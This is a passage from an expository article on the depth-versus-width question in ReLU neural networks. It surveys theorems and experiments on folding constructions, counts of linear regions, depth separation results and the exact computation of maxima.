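On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, the result was closer. A 50-layer network with some of its layers doubled in width had an error of 21.9%, compared with 22.16% for a thin network of 152 layers. A thin network of 200 layers did slightly better, at 21.66%, with fewer parameters than the wide one, but it took about two thirds longer to process each batch of images. In 2025, Fu and colleagues found the same trade-off between speed and accuracy for the number of parameters in small language models.

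### Infinite width

With the usual scaling of weights and learning rates, a network with infinitely many neurons in each layer stops learning features. So many neurons contribute to the output that each has to change only minutely for the network to fit the training examples. In the limit, the hidden neurons respond to every input as they did when their weights were still random, and the network becomes a kernel machine, whose measure of similarity (the kernel) is fixed. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, illustrated this with a model that represents words as lists of numbers. In the kernel limit, the representations of US cities and states stayed essentially random, but when features could change, the two groups separated. Depth also loses its value in the kernel limit. Bietti and Bach (2020), in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes*,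 proved that the kernels of deep fully connected ReLU networks have essentially the same approximation properties as those of shallow ones. These problems come from the scaling rather than from width itself, and Yang and Hu proposed a different scaling, μP, under which even infinitely wide networks learn features. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) finds that these features stay diverse, whereas under another scaling they become more alike. It is less clear how much the missing features matter. Sernau (2024), in *Infinite Width Models That Work*, traced the weak results of kernel limits at least partly to the simple training method they assume, and closed the gap to ordinary networks with a better one. St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, found that although the change in each neuron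 vanishes as width grows, the combined change across a layer does not.

### Narrow networks can imitate wide ones

Proofs in favour of depth show that some small deep networks have no shallow equivalent of reasonable size. *The Expressive Power of Neural Networks* (2017) examined the reverse, whether there are wide, shallow networks that a narrow network can match only if it is vastly larger. The paper proved that for some wide networks the narrow version must exceed a certain polynomial depth, but left open whether it could need to be exponentially larger.

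Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Width is Less Important than Depth in ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that it cannot. Their theorem starts from any ReLU network with d inputs, L hidden layers and a width n of at least d. Its weights lie between −B and B, its inputs lie between −A and A, and the probability density of the inputs has an upper bound. Then for any ε and δ above zero there is a ReLU network of width 5d (or 10, if that is larger) whose output differs from the original's by at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over the inputs. Its depth and its number of parameters are both at most of order

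n²L² log(ABn/ε).

The original has on the order of n²L, so the narrow copy is larger by a factor of about L, times a logarithm.

The narrow network packs all the outputs of a layer into the digits of one number. For example, it could store 0.25, 0.71 and 0.38 as 0.257138, though the actual construction uses binary digits. To compute a neuron of the next layer, it extracts the stored values one after another, multiplies each by its weight and adds the result to a running total. It then packs the neuron's output into a new number and moves on to the next neuron. This takes only a few neurons per layer, but many layers. The extra factor of L arises because rounding errors can grow from layer to layer, so copies of deeper networks have to store more digits. Vardi and colleagues believe this factor shrinks or disappears for networks with a small Lipschitz constant, but they did not prove it.

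Extracting digits requires weights that grow exponentially with n and L. If no weight may exceed 2, a copy of the same width still exists, but the bound on its depth and its number of parameters rises to order n³L³, times the square of a logarithm. The copy can be narrowed further, to a width of d + 2 (again at least 10), but this multiplies the bound by up to another factor of d and a further logarithm. Networks narrower than d cannot approximate every function, however deep they are.

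Vardi and colleagues also give a copy that is exact for every input. It has width 2(d + L) and (2n)^L + 1 hidden layers, so it is practical only when L is very small. If the original network has one hidden layer, the copy has width 2(d + 1) and 2n + 1 hidden layers. Some neurons carry the inputs forward, while the others compute the original hidden neurons one at a time and add up their contributions.

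The copy's number of parameters grows only in proportion to n, as the original's does, but the constant factor can be large. With 10 inputs and 1,000 hidden neurons, the original has 12,001 parameters. The exact copy has width 22 and about 1.01 million parameters, counting the many that are zero.

Vardi and colleagues concluded that depth matters more than width for what a network can represent, since replacing width with depth increases the network's size by at most a polynomial factor, while replacing depth with width can increase it exponentially. They left open which of two equivalent networks is easier to train. They also did not compare running times. The wide network still has an advantage there, because in the example its 1,000 hidden neurons can all be computed at once, while the narrow copy has to compute 2,001 layers in turn.

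## How stacking layers multiplies the pieces of a function

The graph of a ReLU network with a single input consists of straight pieces, and counting them shows why depth saves neurons. Adding neurons to a layer adds pieces, while adding layers can multiply them. Matus Telgarsky turned this observation into a short proof in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks*.

Suppose f has s pieces and g has t pieces. Their sum can change slope only where f or g does, so it has at most s + t − 1 pieces. In the composition f(g(x)), g's output becomes f's input. Along one piece of g, that output moves steadily from one value to another and can pass through all s pieces of f. The same can happen on every piece of g, so the composition can have s·t pieces. If f and g each have ten pieces, their sum has at most 19 and their composition can have 100.

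In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron bends the graph at one point, so m neurons give at most m + 1 pieces. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives a weighted sum that is straight on each piece, so the sum can cross zero only once there. The m neurons of that layer can therefore cut each piece into up to m + 1 smaller ones. With l hidden layers of width m, the limit is (m + 1)^l. *Bounding and Counting Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Serra, Tjandraatmadja and Ramalingam, 2018) gives a more general formula that implies the same limit.

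### The folding map

Telgarsky's proof needs a small network that produces many pieces when we repeat it. Two ReLU neurons are enough:

T(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½).

Between 0 and ½, only the first neuron is active, so T(x) = 2x rises from 0 to 1. Beyond ½, the second neuron is also active, so the slope is 2 − 4 = −2 and T falls back to 0 at x = 1. The inputs x and 1 − x give the same output, as if we had folded the interval in the middle and stretched it back to its original length.

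Applying T twice gives four pieces. They are 4x up to ¼, 2 − 4x up to ½, 4x − 2 up to ¾, and 4 − 4x up to 1. A third application gives eight pieces with slopes of 8 and −8:

| x | 0 | ⅛ | ¼ | ⅜ | ½ | ⅝ | ¾ | ⅞ | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| one fold | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 | ¾ | ½ | ¼ | 0 |
| two folds | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| three folds | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

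After k folds there are 2^k pieces, and each fold takes one hidden layer of two neurons.

### A million points with alternating labels

In the 2015 proof, a network must classify 2^k evenly spaced points (0, 1/2^k, 2/2^k and so on) whose labels alternate between 0 and 1. The network's answer is 1 if its output is at least ½ and 0 otherwise. A network of k folds classifies every point correctly, as the last row of the table shows for k = 3.

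With k = 20 there are 1,048,576 points, and 20 folds take 40 neurons. (Telgarsky's version also applies a ReLU to the result of each fold, which makes the output zero for inputs outside the interval. This version needs at most 80 neurons.) Since every fold uses the same weights, a recurrent network, which applies the same layers repeatedly, can do the task for any k with a fixed number of parameters.

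To see what a shallow network needs, consider any function with t pieces. It crosses the level ½ at most once within each piece and once at each of the t − 1 joins, so its answers are constant on at most 2t intervals. Intervals that contain one or two points account for at most 4t of the n points. In an interval with three or more points, the labels alternate but the answer doesn't, so at least a third of the answers are wrong. The share of errors is therefore at least

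(n − 4t) / 3n.

This is below 1/6 only if t is larger than n/8. With k = 20, that means more than 2^17 = 131,072 pieces. Since the number of pieces is at most (m + 1)^l, we can then calculate the smallest possible number of neurons at each depth.

We can also work out how many neurons are enough. Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014), in *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, used wider layers that fold the interval several times at once. A layer of p neurons can compute

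max(0, px) − 2max(0, px − 1) + 2max(0, px − 2) − …,

which zigzags between 0 and 1 in p pieces. With p = 2 this is the map T, and the alternating weights are those of the parity network described earlier. Two layers of 1,024 neurons produce 1,024² pieces, exactly the 2^20 that the task calls for. The table assumes that all hidden layers have the same width.

| Hidden layers | Neurons needed for an error below 1/6 | Neurons that suffice for no errors |
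|---|---|---|
| 1 | at least 131,072 | 1,048,576 |
| 2 | at least 724 | 2,048 |
| 4 | at least 76 | 128 |
| 10 | at least 30 | 40 |
| 20 | at least 20 | 40 |

Deep networks need far fewer neurons than very shallow ones, but a second hidden layer removes most of that gap. A network with four layers needs only about three times as many neurons as one with twenty. The difference in parameters is larger. Four fully connected layers of 32 neurons have 3,265 parameters, while twenty layers of two neurons have 121.

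### A gap at every depth

For any fixed number of layers, small networks will fail on a task with enough alternating points. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved a more general version of this. For every whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 7 hidden layers and 3k³ + 12 neurons that shallower networks cannot approximate unless they are very large. A network with fewer than k hidden layers needs more than 2^k neurons to match the deep network's output with an average error below 1/64 over all inputs between 0 and 1.

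This theorem covers the whole range of input values and any number of inputs, while the 2015 proof dealt with labels at chosen points. It also applies to shallow networks with other kinds of units, such as those that output the largest of their inputs, although the limit on the number of units is then lower. The argument still relies on counting how often each function crosses ½. In the bound on crossings, the number of layers is the exponent and the number of neurons is in the base.

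For small k the theorem shows no saving. With k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 neurons, while the theorem rules out only shallow networks with up to 1,024. With k = 20, the deep network has 24,012 neurons in 16,007 hidden layers, while a network with 19 hidden layers or fewer needs more than a million neurons. Zhao presents a later version in which the depths are closer. When networks with at most L layers and 2^L neurons approximate T applied L² + 2 times, their average error is at least 1/32. For L = 20, the deep network has 804 neurons in 402 hidden layers, while a network with 20 layers needs more than a million neurons to get below that error. The deep network still has twenty times as many layers, so we can't tell from either theorem what a single extra layer can save.

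### From folds to smooth curves

Few people need a sawtooth with half a million teeth, but the fold is also useful for computing smooth functions. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, describe how earlier theorists used it to approximate squares:

x² ≈ x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − T(T(T(x)))/64 − …

For x = 0.3, the first three folds give 0.6, 0.8 and 0.4. The approximation starts at 0.3 and becomes 0.15, 0.1 and then 0.09375, approaching the correct value of 0.09. Each fold divides the largest possible error by four, so after ten folds it is about 0.0000002. The network then has 30 neurons, because each layer needs a third neuron to keep the running total. A network with one hidden layer would need more than 700 pieces, and about as many neurons, to match this accuracy.

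This saving is smaller than the sawtooth's, but it applies to a function that people use. As with the smooth neurons described earlier, squares can be combined to give products, and theorists have used both to approximate many other smooth functions.

### Regions with more than one input

With two inputs, the graph is a surface made of flat facets, and each facet lies above a region of the plane. A neuron in the first hidden layer is zero on one side of a straight line and positive on the other. The lines of N neurons divide the plane into at most 1 + N + N(N − 1)/2 regions. For d inputs, the maximum is the sum of C(N, j) for j from 0 to d, where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j neurons out of N.

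Montúfar and colleagues showed that L hidden layers of n neurons each, with n at least d, can produce at least

⌊n/d⌋^(d(L−1)) · [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)]

regions, where ⌊n/d⌋ is n/d rounded down. Take two inputs and four hidden layers of eight neurons. In each of the first three layers, four neurons fold the horizontal axis into four segments and the other four do the same to the vertical axis. A layer thus lays 16 squares on top of one another, and three layers lay 16³ = 4,096 on top of one another. The last layer draws eight lines, which make 37 regions, and this pattern reappears in every square. The total is 4,096 × 37 = 151,552 regions.

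A single layer with the same 32 neurons gives at most 529 regions. The deep network has more parameters (249 versus 129), but even a single layer with 249 parameters gives at most 1,954 regions.

Counting regions overstates how flexible the deep network is, because its 249 parameters cannot set 151,552 formulas independently. In this construction, most regions are copies of others. Montúfar and colleagues acknowledged this rigidity and suggested it might help deep networks generalise.

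The advantage also depends on having few inputs. Serra and colleagues proved that if there are at least as many inputs as neurons, a single hidden layer of N neurons can produce more regions than any deeper network that divides the same neurons equally among its layers. The shallow network can then reach the maximum of 2^N regions, one for every combination of active and inactive neurons.

Four neurons in one layer can divide a space with four inputs into 16 regions, but arranging them in two layers of two gives at most 11 (4 + 3 + 3 + 1). The first layer makes four regions. Where both of its neurons are active, the second layer can cut the region into four. In each of the two regions where only one is active, the second layer receives a single varying number and can make at most three pieces. Where neither is active, it receives only zeros and cannot cut the region. Images often have more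 pixels than a small network has neurons, so this case is not unusual.

### How many regions ordinary networks have

The constructions above need carefully chosen weights, whereas training starts from random ones. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick proved that, for networks with random weights, the average number of regions along a line through the input space is proportional to the number of neurons and hardly depends on how they are arranged in layers.

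A neuron adds a boundary wherever its weighted sum crosses zero. With ordinary random weights, the sum changes at a moderate rate, so it crosses zero only a few times over a limited range, even in a late layer. But in the network of 20 folds, one neuron in the last layer has to switch on or off 524,288 times. For this to happen, either the sum must change very steeply or the layers must be coordinated very precisely. When Hanin and Rolnick added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a sawtooth network, most of the teeth disappeared.

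Montúfar and colleagues argued in 2014 that their large region counts were not isolated cases, because a small enough change to the weights preserves every region. That is correct, but as they also noted, the probability of drawing such weights at random can be tiny.

*Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* also tracks the number of regions along a line as networks learn to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images. The networks reached 95–98% accuracy on test images. The number of regions was close to the number of neurons before training. It fell slightly at first, then recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 passes through the data.

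In a second paper, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (2019), Hanin and Rolnick extended the result to regions of the whole input space. For N neurons and d inputs, with N much larger than d, they expect a random network of any depth to have about N^d/d! regions, the same as a network with one hidden layer. To try to increase the number, they trained networks with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons to memorise random points with random labels, a task for which more regions should help.

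| Two inputs, 96 neurons | Regions |
|---|---|
| One hidden layer, maximum | 4,657 |
| Three hidden layers, expected with random weights | about 4,608 |
| Three hidden layers, possible with chosen weights | at least 34.7 million |

The number of regions rose during training, but only by a small factor. Changing the learning rate or the size of the initial weights made little difference, and training failed when there was too much to memorise. Hanin and Rolnick concluded that depth may be useful more for its effect on optimisation than for what it allows a network to represent.

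The evidence is stronger for random networks than for trained ones. The theorem assumes that the neurons' sums do not become too steep and that the biases do not cluster too tightly, and training is not guaranteed to preserve these conditions. The experiments also used small networks. For random networks, *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* (2025) has since made the result more exact by proving that a very wide network with one input has, on average, about one region per neuron, whichever layers the neurons are in.

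A typical deep network can be hard to replace with a shallow one even if it has few regions. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) proves that, for generic parameters, a wider but shallower network cannot compute exactly the same function. It might still approximate the function well.

Milkert and colleagues tested whether having more pieces would help if training preserved them. In their networks, each layer folds the interval at a point that training can move, and a network with k layers has 2^k pieces wherever those points are. They trained the fold points first, then let ordinary training change the weights freely. Using networks with five hidden layers of four neurons each, they fitted smooth curves and compared the best of 30 runs with the best of 30 ordinary ones. For x³, their mean squared error was 0.00000008, compared with 0.00002 for the ordinary network. For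 part of a sine wave, it was lower by a factor of nearly 900. About half of the ordinary networks failed completely because all the neurons in some layer had become inactive.

The folded networks were also more accurate between the training points, by a factor of about 40 for x³ but only about 3 for x¹¹. Milkert and colleagues also put their folding layers into the final part of a network that classifies ImageNet pictures. This network learned faster at first but ended with about the same accuracy as the original, perhaps because very precise curves don't matter much for classifying pictures. The experiments on curves still show that ordinary training can fail to find far more accurate networks of the same size.

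### When weights count instead of neurons

After k folds, the pieces of the sawtooth have steepness 2^k, so its Lipschitz constant is also 2^k. With k = 20, moving the input by a millionth can change the output from 0 to 1, so a measurement error of that size would make the answer meaningless. *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* already warns that a statistical analysis based on Lipschitz constants can erase the benefit of depth.

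Nakhleh and Nowak (2026), in *Deep Neural Variation Spaces*, made this objection precise by measuring a network by its weights instead of its neurons. They multiply the absolute values of the weights along each path from an input to the output, then add up the products. A function's norm at a given depth is roughly the smallest total among networks of that depth, of any width, that compute it. They proved that for ReLU networks with one input, any number of extra hidden layers can at most halve the norm.

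With one hidden layer, the norm is at least the sum of all the changes in slope. The sawtooth changes slope by 2^(k+1) at each of 2^k − 1 points. Its norm at any depth is therefore at least half the total, or

(2^k − 1) · 2^k,

which is about 1.1 trillion for k = 20. No weight in the folding network is larger than 4, but the products grow with every layer. By this measure, depth saves almost nothing.

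The folds multiply the pieces only because each one stretches its result back to full length. If we multiply T by 1/6 to keep the weights small, its output never exceeds 1/6. It therefore never reaches the next fold at 1/2, and the next layer only rescales it. Three applications give T(x)/54, a single low triangle. Any factor up to 1/2 also produces a single triangle.

This conclusion depends on the choice of norm. Weight decay, a common addition to training, penalises the sum of the squared weights, and Nakhleh and Nowak acknowledge that several advantages of depth remain under that measure. For the sawtooth with k = 20, the folding network's squared weights and biases add up to about 790, while those of a network with one hidden layer must add up to more than four trillion. Nakhleh and Nowak argue that the sum of squares doesn't reflect how weights compound across layers. Doubling every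 weight in a network with 20 hidden layers and no biases makes its output about two million times larger but only quadruples the sum of squares.

With several inputs, their theorem still limits how fast a function of small norm can oscillate along any straight line, at every depth. But it no longer implies that extra layers are worthless. The pyramid

max(0, a − |x₁ − c₁| − … − |x_d − c_d|)

does not oscillate at all. For two or more inputs it has a finite norm with two hidden layers and an infinite one with a single hidden layer. Nakhleh and Nowak know of only a few such functions, and whether a third hidden layer would add any more is an open question.

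## How many neurons a single extra layer can save

Eldan and Shamir (2016), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, isolated the effect of one extra layer, which Telgarsky's theorem does not do. For every large enough number of inputs d, they found a function that a network with two hidden layers can compute with a width of order d^4.75. A network with one hidden layer has a mean squared error of at least c on this function unless its width exceeds c·e^(cd), where c is a positive constant that does not depend on d. The result holds for weights of any size and for practically every activation function.

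Their function is approximately radial, meaning it depends almost entirely on the distance from the origin. Two hidden layers can compute such a function in two steps. The first layer approximates x₁², x₂² and so on, using a separate group of neurons for each input, and these squares add up to the squared distance. The second layer applies a function of one variable to that sum. Neither step takes many neurons, because each only has to approximate functions of a single number.

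Barron's description of functions as sums of waves also shows why one hidden layer fails. Each wave can be drawn as a point whose direction from the origin is the wave's direction and whose distance is its frequency. A neuron's output varies only along the direction of its weights, so all its waves lie on one line through the origin, and the waves of n neurons lie on n lines. Eldan and Shamir measured the error under a specially chosen distribution of inputs, which thickens each line into a tube of fixed radius. Far from the origin, n tubes cover only about n·e^(−d) of a sphere, so covering a substantial part of the sphere takes exponentially many neurons. A radial function has waves of equal strength in every direction. If many of them have high frequencies, most of their strength lies outside the tubes, where the network has no waves to match them.

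The function therefore also needs strong high-frequency waves. Eldan and Shamir divided a region around the origin into about d² thin concentric shells and gave each shell a plus or minus sign at random. They proved that at least one choice of signs leaves enough strength at high frequencies. Barron had warned in 1993 that his bound was weak for radial functions, and this proof shows that some radial functions do need exponentially many neurons.

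### A simpler function: the ball

A function made of randomly signed shells is rather contrived. In *Depth-Width Tradeoffs in Approximating Natural Functions with Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2016) used a function that is 1 inside a d-dimensional ball of radius 1 and 0 outside it. A network with two hidden layers and a width of order d²/δ can approximate this function with a mean squared error of at most δ. For some input distribution, a network with one hidden layer has an error of at least c/d⁴, where c is a positive constant, unless its width is exponential in d.

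The proof builds on the earlier one. Each shell is a larger ball minus a smaller one, so the earlier function is a sum of about d² differences between balls. If narrow networks with one hidden layer could approximate every ball closely enough, we could approximate the whole sum by putting them side by side, which the earlier proof showed is impossible. The errors of the d² terms can add up, so the proof only rules out approximating every ball very closely.

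Safran and Shamir also trained networks on this function, using 500,000 random points with 100 inputs each. A network with hidden layers of 100 and 20 neurons was clearly more accurate than networks with one hidden layer of 100, 200, 400 or 800 neurons. The largest of these had about 82,000 parameters, compared with about 12,000 for the deeper network. Each doubling of the width also helped less than the one before. Safran and Shamir attributed the gap in accuracy to approximation error, but some of it could come from training. Their theorem can't rule this out, because with 100 inputs the 1/d⁴ in its lower bound on error is only a hundred-millionth, and the theorem uses a different distribution of inputs from the experiment.

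### Why the next layer took ten years

Both proofs compare one hidden layer with two. For the next ten years, nobody proved an exponential gap between any two larger fixed depths, not even between two hidden layers and twenty. Telgarsky's theorem did not provide one, because its deep network needs more layers as the gap grows.

Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Neural Networks with Small Weights and Depth-Separation Barriers*, proved that researchers cannot use radial functions to show the benefit of a third hidden layer when the input distribution is also radial and meets mild conditions. In that case, if a network with some fixed number of layers and polynomial width can approximate a radial function, a network with two hidden layers and polynomial width can too.

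The other obstacle comes from the theory of circuits. A threshold circuit is a network that takes bits as inputs and consists entirely of threshold neurons, which output only 0 or 1. Håstad's proof works for AND and OR gates but not for these neurons, which can compute parity with a single hidden layer. Theorists have tried for decades to prove that deeper threshold circuits can do more than shallow ones of similar size. They have proved this only for two hidden layers compared with one, and only if the weights of the shallower circuit grow no faster than a power of d.

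Vardi and Shamir showed that progress on neural networks would often solve these circuit problems too. They convert any network of fixed depth into a deeper one that rounds its inputs, writes them as binary digits and does all the arithmetic on the digits. Apart from its first and last layers, the new network is a threshold circuit. If we could always rebuild such circuits with fewer layers without making them vastly larger, we could do the same for the original network, so a network that can't be rebuilt this way implies a threshold circuit that can't be either. The table shows what would follow from proving that some larger fixed number of layers can save more than a polynomial number of neurons.

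| Hidden layers in the shallower network | What the proof would show about threshold circuits |
|---|---|
| 2 | nothing new, as far as theorists know |
| 3 | one hidden layer is not always enough, even with weights of any size |
| 4 | two hidden layers are not always enough |
| 5 or more | three or more hidden layers are not always enough |

The last row is especially difficult. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich showed in 1997 that most known methods for proving that circuits are too weak to compute a function would also distinguish pseudorandom functions from random ones. Pseudorandom functions are easy to compute but pass every efficient test for randomness. Small threshold circuits with three hidden layers can compute some candidates for such functions. If even one candidate is truly pseudorandom, the usual methods cannot work at that depth or beyond.

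These implications hold only when the function's values grow at most polynomially with d, nearly all the inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, and the inputs do not cluster too tightly. A proof about a problem that breaks one of these conditions may have no implications for circuits.

### An exponential saving at every depth

In August 2026, Safran found such a proof. For every number of hidden layers L, he constructed a function with values between 0 and 1 that a network with L + 1 hidden layers computes exactly. The width of this network is at most C·d⁴, where C is a constant. Any network with L hidden layers and a width of at most

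2^d / (2dL)

has a mean squared error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights. A network that always outputs ½ has an error of 1/12, so a network within this width can at best halve the error of a constant guess.

For one hidden layer against two, the formula gives:

| Inputs | d⁴ | Width that one hidden layer must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 160,000 | 26,214 |
| 40 | 2.56 million | 13.7 billion |

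The theorem shows no saving with 20 inputs, but it does with 40, even though C is larger than 1. Working through the proof gives a width of roughly 11d⁴, or about 29 million neurons for 40 inputs, still several hundred times smaller than 13.7 billion. More layers hardly change the comparison, since a network with ten hidden layers must have a width of more than 1.37 billion to match one with eleven.

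The proof adds one layer at a time. It starts with the tent 1 − |x₁| on a cube, which no linear function can approximate with a mean squared error below 1/12. Safran then shrinks this function and places 2^d copies of it near the corners of a larger cube. An extra hidden layer with a width of order d⁴ maps every small cube back onto the original one, so the later layers need to compute the function only once. The folds described earlier overlay pieces in a similar way.

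A shallower network cannot treat all the copies at once. Each ReLU neuron in its first layer switches on or off along a flat boundary. If the copies sat exactly at the corners, a single boundary could pass through half of them. Safran moves each copy slightly, so that no boundary can touch more than d. A first layer of w neurons then cuts at most wd of the 2^d copies. On any copy that it misses, all its neurons are either on or off throughout, so the layer computes a linear function and we can merge it with the next layer. There, the network effectively has one layer fewer and has to compute the previous function in the sequence, which is already known to be too hard for it. After L rounds, the error is at least

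(1/12) · (1 − wd/2^d)^L.

With w = 2^d/(2dL), the second factor is at least ½, which gives the 1/24 in the theorem.

The copies must be tiny for this to work. Their sides are shorter than 2^(−d³), so a function that rises from 0 to 1 within one is extremely steep. Safran stretches the inputs until the function's Lipschitz constant is 1, but this moves them more than 2^(d³) away from the origin. When d = 40, that distance is over 2^64,000, while the largest number in standard 64-bit arithmetic is about 2^1,024. The theorem settles what networks can represent using exact real numbers, but its inputs are too large for the arithmetic computers ordinarily use.

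These distances are also why the proof has no known consequences for threshold circuits. Safran considers it a natural next step to prove a result for three hidden layers versus two with inputs at polynomial distance, because this would not require solving a major circuit problem first.

### Gentle functions and ordinary inputs

Steep functions, distant inputs and small errors are partly interchangeable. If we stretch the inputs tenfold, the function becomes ten times less steep. If we divide its output by ten, both its steepness and the approximation error fall tenfold. Safran, Eldan and Shamir (2019), in *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, pointed out that every known gap between one hidden layer and two relied on the function getting steeper, the inputs more distant or the allowed error smaller as d grew, so it was unclear whether the number of inputs itself caused the difficulty.

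They fixed all three and found that, for radial functions, the exponential gap disappears. If a radial function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and its inputs lie within distance 1 of the origin, one hidden layer can approximate it within any fixed error ε at every point, with a width that grows only as a power of d. However, the exponent in their bound is of order 1/ε⁹, which is a billion for ε = 0.1. They also proved that the width cannot in general be polynomial in both d and 1/ε.

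Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, extended this to functions that need not be radial. They considered any function with Lipschitz constant K, with inputs spread evenly over the cube from −1 to 1. For fixed K and a fixed root-mean-square error ε, the width that one hidden layer needs again grows only as a power of d, even if the hidden weights are random and only the output weights depend on the function. An extra layer therefore cannot save exponentially many neurons in d at any fixed accuracy when the inputs are uniform and the function's steepness does not grow with d.

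Part of the explanation is that such functions vary little over most of the cube. If the Lipschitz constant is 1, the standard deviation of the function's values is at most 2/π, or about 0.64, no matter how many inputs there are, so a constant function is a tolerable approximation.

The theorem rules out one kind of exponential gap, but it doesn't show that a single layer is practical, because a polynomial width can still be very large. The exponent in the bound grows like (K/ε)², so halving the error ε quadruples the exponent. With K = 1, ε = 0.1 and 1,000 inputs, the formula gives a width of about 10^108 if we set its unknown constant to 1. Hsu and colleagues proved a nearly matching lower bound, but only for random hidden weights. Networks with well-chosen hidden weights might need far fewer neurons, and so might deeper networks.

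The distribution of inputs also matters. In a second paper, *Depth Separations in Neural Networks*, Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2024) found an exponential gap for a function whose Lipschitz constant stays bounded, with inputs in a ball of radius 1 and a fixed error of 0.05. Two hidden layers of polynomial width are enough to approximate the function, but a single hidden layer needs either exponential width or exponentially large weights. The function comes from the problem of counting the positions where two lists of bits both have a 1 and deciding whether the count is odd. Most of the inputs lie very close to one of exponentially many points that represent these lists. This is consistent with the result for uniform inputs, because a network can be accurate on average over the whole cube and still be wrong near these points.

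Bortolotto, Ganacim and Oliveira (2026), in *Depth Separation for Neural Networks Under Gaussian Measure*, proved a gap for a more familiar distribution, in which each input follows an independent bell curve. Their function is

sin(4π√d · (x₁² + … + x_d²)).

For a small fixed error and d inputs, two hidden layers with a width of order d^3.5 are enough. One hidden layer needs a width of order 2^(d/4)/d² if its weights grow at most linearly with d. Ignoring constant factors, the width for one layer exceeds the width for two only above about 160 inputs. Bortolotto and colleagues checked all their results with the proof checker Lean.

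The inputs in this theorem are ordinary, but the function oscillates rapidly. A typical input with 100 coordinates is about 10 away from the origin, and moving it outward by 1/400 takes the sine through a full cycle. The cycles become shorter as the number of coordinates, d, grows. None of these results shows an exponential gap for a function of fixed steepness with evenly spread inputs and a fixed error. The theorem of Hsu and colleagues implies that no such gap exists between one hidden layer and two.

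### Computing a maximum exactly

Theorists have also studied how many layers a ReLU network needs to compute a function exactly, with no limit on its width. Their usual test case is the maximum of n numbers. Every continuous function of d inputs made of finitely many linear pieces is a weighted sum of maxima of at most d + 1 linear functions. A depth that is enough to compute the maximum of d + 1 numbers is therefore enough for all these functions.

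Three ReLU neurons can compute the maximum of two numbers:

max(a, b) = max(0, a − b) + max(0, b) − max(0, −b).

For more numbers, each hidden layer can compare the remaining numbers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. For n numbers, this takes log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up, so three or four numbers need two layers and five to eight need three.

A network with one hidden layer cannot compute the maximum of three numbers. The graph of max(0, x, y), for example, has three creases that start at the origin and each run in one direction only. A neuron in a single hidden layer creases the graph along an entire straight line, with the same sharpness everywhere, and adding such creases together cannot produce one that stops at the origin.

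In 2021, Christoph Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that two hidden layers could not compute the maximum of five numbers. Bakaev, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues (2025) refuted this in *Better Neural Network Expressivity* by writing the maximum as a combination of nine terms that two hidden layers can compute. They also reduced the number of hidden layers used to compute the maximum of n numbers, for larger n, to log₃(n − 2), rounded up, plus one.

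Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026) went further with a computer search in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*. They fixed a large set of candidate terms and solved a system of linear equations for the weights, using exact fractions so that any solution is a proof. The current version shows that two hidden layers can compute the maximum of up to twelve numbers, up from ten in an early version. Two hidden layers are therefore enough for every continuous piecewise-linear function of up to eleven inputs. For the maximum of n numbers, where n is greater than twelve, the construction takes log₆(n/2) hidden layers, rounded up, plus one.

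| Hidden layers that suffice | 5 numbers | 12 numbers | 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Bakaev and colleagues | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Rueß and colleagues | 2 | 2 | 5 |

Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found different formulas for the maximum of five to eight numbers. The first hidden layer computes the maxima of pairs, and the second compares sums of these maxima. In August 2026, they called it completely open whether some fixed number of layers is enough to compute the maximum of n numbers for every n.

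Two preprints from October 2026 may have answered this question. *A Witnessing Duality for ReLU Network Depth* (2026) cites both, one by Surya Tallavarjula and Seyed Ali Rastegar and the other by Jakob Paul Zimmermann. According to both titles, two hidden layers suffice. If their proofs are correct and cover every n, two hidden layers are enough to compute any continuous piecewise-linear function exactly.

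A network might still need an extra layer to stay small. Finding the largest of n numbers through a tournament of pairwise comparisons takes about 3n neurons, whereas Safran proved earlier in 2026 that a network with two hidden layers needs at least on the order of n². His August paper proves an exponential gap between two and three hidden layers for another function, which is defined on the d-dimensional cube [−1, 1]^d and has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2√d. Three hidden layers with a width of order d⁴ compute it exactly, while two need at least 2^(d−1)/d neurons in the first layer, or about 13.7 billion for 40 inputs.

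The proof uses the creases of max(0, x, y). Safran's function contains this pattern at 2^(d−1) points, and at each of them some neuron in the first of the two hidden layers must switch on or off. Otherwise the first layer would be linear near that point, and the second would have to produce the pattern alone, which a single hidden layer cannot do. Because the points are slightly displaced, as in his other proof, each neuron can switch at no more than d of them. The argument doesn't require distant inputs or an extremely steep function, but it applies only to exact computation. A much narrower network might still approximate the function well.

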